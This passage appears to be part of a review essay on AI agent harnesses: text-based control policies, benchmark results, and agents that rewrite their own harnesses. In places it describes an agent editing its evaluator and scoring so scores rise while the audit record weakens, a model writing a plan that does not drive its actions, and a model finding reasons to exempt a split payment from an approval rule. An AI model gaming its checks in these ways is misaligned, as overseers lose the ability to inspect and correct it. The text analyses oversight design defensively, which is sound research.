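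When a capability moves into the model, how much an overseer can still inspect depends on how it moves. With MemAct, an overseer can see in a log when the model removed something from its context, because it did so through a tool call. With MemoryLLM, the memory update leaves no readable entry. Sang and colleagues also describe methods that have several agents solve tasks together, then train a single model on the records so it can do the same work without external coordination. An overseer could have read the messages between the agents, but in the single model that exchange may remain only as part of its reasoning, or not at all.

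### Rules that outlive their reason

Anthropic gives a small example of control logic that became unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers added context resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this in the same harness, and Anthropic calls the resets "dead weight". It concludes that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model can't do, and that developers need to keep questioning them.

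Better models can also lead to more structure outside the model. Anthropic first put each agent in one container partly because earlier models could not manage several environments at once. Later models could, which made the divided design of Managed Agents practical.

Some outdated assumptions are more dangerous than others. An unnecessary reset wastes some computation, but a security measure that works only because the model isn't clever enough to get around it may fail without warning. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox, as Managed Agents does, should protect them longer because it depends less on the model's limits.

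### Control policy as editable text

One compromise is to keep control logic outside the model but write it in ordinary language. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* puts a run's policy into a document that describes the stages, the roles, the evidence to keep, and when to retry or stop. Code still handles whatever must be exact, such as running tests, parsing results and enforcing the sandbox. A typical clause allows the agent to run a verifier only after producing a candidate patch. The paper advises against phrases like "be careful" because they don't define any observable behaviour.

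A shared runtime carries out the policy document. It consists of a simple agent with a terminal and fixed instructions for interpreting such documents. A parent agent reads the policy and delegates the work to child agents, which makes each handover visible.

The researchers tested three harnesses with GPT-5.4 mini. Each came in three versions: the original code, the policy text given to Codex as ordinary instructions, and the same text executed by the runtime, which also ran on Codex. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

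| Benchmark | Original code | Text as instructions | Text with the runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 73.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 36.0% | 57.3% | 53.9% |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 47.1% | 47.9% | 46.3% |

Plain language can therefore direct real runs without a large loss of performance. But the experiment doesn't show that text is better than code, because the code versions didn't run on Codex. Comparing the two text versions is fairer, and in that comparison the runtime lowered the score on every benchmark.

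In return, the runtime made agents follow the intended procedure somewhat more closely on software repair, where coverage of the expected stages rose from 0.75 to 0.82 (1 is a full match with the code harness). On terminal tasks, coverage was 0.57 with or without the runtime. The extra handovers also lost information. The score for information retained was 0.32 on software repair and 0.55 on terminal tasks, compared with 1.00 for the version without handovers.

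The terminal code harness scored low because GPT-5.4 mini often got stuck in a loop when it tried to finish. Another group had optimized the harness for Claude Opus 4.6, and it required the model to call a completion tool twice before stopping. In the failing cases, GPT-5.4 mini made the first call but answered the confirmation request with the word "DONE" and no tool call. The harness cancelled the pending completion and returned a warning that no tool had been used. The model then ran a harmless command, and the cycle began again.

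Of 89 runs, 66 timed out, 21 of them after solving the task. One of those 21 continued to its one-hour limit and used 5.4 million input tokens. The code version performed worst of the three, but its failure was easy to explain because anyone could compare the stopping rule with the trace.

### What a reader gains when a model interprets the policy

The text versions are much shorter. The software repair policy is 2,900 tokens, against 60,100 for the original code, so a person could read it in about ten minutes. This comparison overstates the reduction, because the larger count includes code for functions that the text version still needs Codex and the runtime to provide. Having the policy in one place is still useful.

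Separate sections also let researchers add one module at a time. Instructions to keep the agent's state in files raised the OSWorld score from 44.4% to 58.3%. These percentages fit a sample of 36 tasks, so the gain is probably only five tasks. On software repair, searching through several candidate solutions raised agent calls from 1.1 to 5.7 per task, while the score fell by 1.6 points. A developer who saw only the policy might have expected the extra search to help.

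The main limit of a text policy is that it doesn't determine the next step. Ordinary code applies the same rule whenever the same state occurs, whereas text in the context only changes the probabilities in $\pi_m(a_t \mid c_t)$. In OSWorld, for instance, agents sometimes completed a task through shell commands instead of the graphical program. The policy allowed this because it specified the evidence of success but not the method, but nobody could have predicted from the text which method an agent would use.

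Letting a model interpret rules can also be an advantage. In the invented payment log, the harness let the split payment through because it checked each amount separately. A model that read the company's approval rule might recognize that both payments belonged to one invoice, but it might also find a reason to make an exception. An auditor could learn from the rule's text what the company wanted and what to look for in the trace, but could not tell from it how the model would act. The paper acknowledges this uncertainty and recommends that production systems keep safety, permissions and evaluation in code.

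### Harnesses that agents revise

Agents can now write the control logic themselves. *HarnessX* (2026) traces how automatic optimization spread from prompts to workflows and then to the whole harness, including its source code. The 2023 argument for transparency already included a similar idea, that language models could propose readable structures and search among them, letting developers use more computation without giving up transparency.

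*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) comes fairly close to this idea. It represents each editable component as a file, so that changes are visible and reversible, and condenses millions of tokens of traces into evidence that an editing agent can search. Each edit comes with a prediction, which the system checks against the next round of results. Ten rounds of edits produced the rise to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2 mentioned earlier, compared with 71.9% for Codex. A correct prediction shows that the agent anticipated an edit's effect, but the agent's explanation could still be wrong. The gains came from changes to tools, middleware and long-term memory, which someone who reviewed only the system prompt would have missed.

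The edits in *Self-Harness* (2026) can also be read as differences between two versions of the code. GLM-5's score rose from 46.1% to 57.0% with edits that included making changes to the environment persist between shell commands and moving the agent from exploring to building and testing. The edits that were kept were specific to the model and the type of task, so they may become outdated like Anthropic's resets. A developer would need to know which weakness each one was meant to fix.

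In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), a frozen model solves tasks, then reads the complete records and edits the harness that runs it. Starting from 49 lines of code, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced a harness that gained about 5 points and matched Claude Code and Codex on the benchmarks used for the search. Sol's harness also matched Codex on five other benchmarks. The weaker GLM-5.3-Flash gained less than 2 points, and the harness written by GPT-5.6 Luna did worse than the original 49 lines.

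These results suggest that a strong model needs little harness, since the 49-line harness scored only about 5 points below the commercial products. They also suggest that stronger models gain more from revising their harness. But Xu's stronger models both wrote the edits and used them, so the results don't show whether they gained more because they wrote better harnesses or because they used them better.

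An automatic search for better harnesses keeps them readable only if something in the process requires it. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which one agent works, another evaluates and a third edits the harness. The paper reports no experiments yet. The score depends first on whether the worker completed the task and then on speed, so the faster of two successful harnesses wins even if nobody can follow it. A second loop can revise the whole process, including the evaluator's instructions, the scoring and the information the worker's run exposes. An edit could therefore raise the score while weakening the record people would use to judge it.

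Developers could prevent this by putting the log, the permission rules and the final tests where the editing agent can't change them. They would also have to reject edits that reviewers can't explain, which could slow the search. In *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) list harnesses that improve themselves without losing earlier abilities as an open problem. They value code because people and software can execute and inspect it, but their definition of code excludes the model's internal reasoning. Even if an agent writes a readable harness, people may be unable to read its reasons for the edits.

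### Performance and inspection are separate questions

People who expect harnesses to shrink often conflate the claim that external control logic will stop improving performance with the claim that it will stop being useful for inspection. Anthropic's resets and Xu's 49-line harness provide some support for the first claim, though Xu's harness still improved with more code. Neither result supports the second. For example, people could still use Anthropic's session log to see what happened in a run even if the log added nothing to the score.

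Sang and colleagues don't make the second claim either. They expect the surrounding software to shift from compensating for the model's weaknesses to supporting the model, and they describe tracing and debugging an agent's decisions as much more complex than ordinary system monitoring.

The two claims are connected when a harness only prompts the model to do something. A model that has learned to plan without writing anything down may still write a plan when prompted, while something else determines its actions. This may have happened with Qwen3.6, whose MedWeb score did not depend on the planning tool. An investigator could test this by changing the plan during a run and checking whether the model's actions change. An enforced rule, such as a payment block, works however the model arrived at the decision to pay.

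Keeping control visible can also lower performance. In the experiments with text policies, the runtime's separate roles and handovers lowered the score by 1.6 to 4.0 points compared with giving the same text as plain instructions. That drop might be acceptable to a hospital that has to account for each action, but not to a company competing for first place on a leaderboard. The drop could shrink if the handovers lost less information, or grow if training gives models better ways of working than the policy allows.
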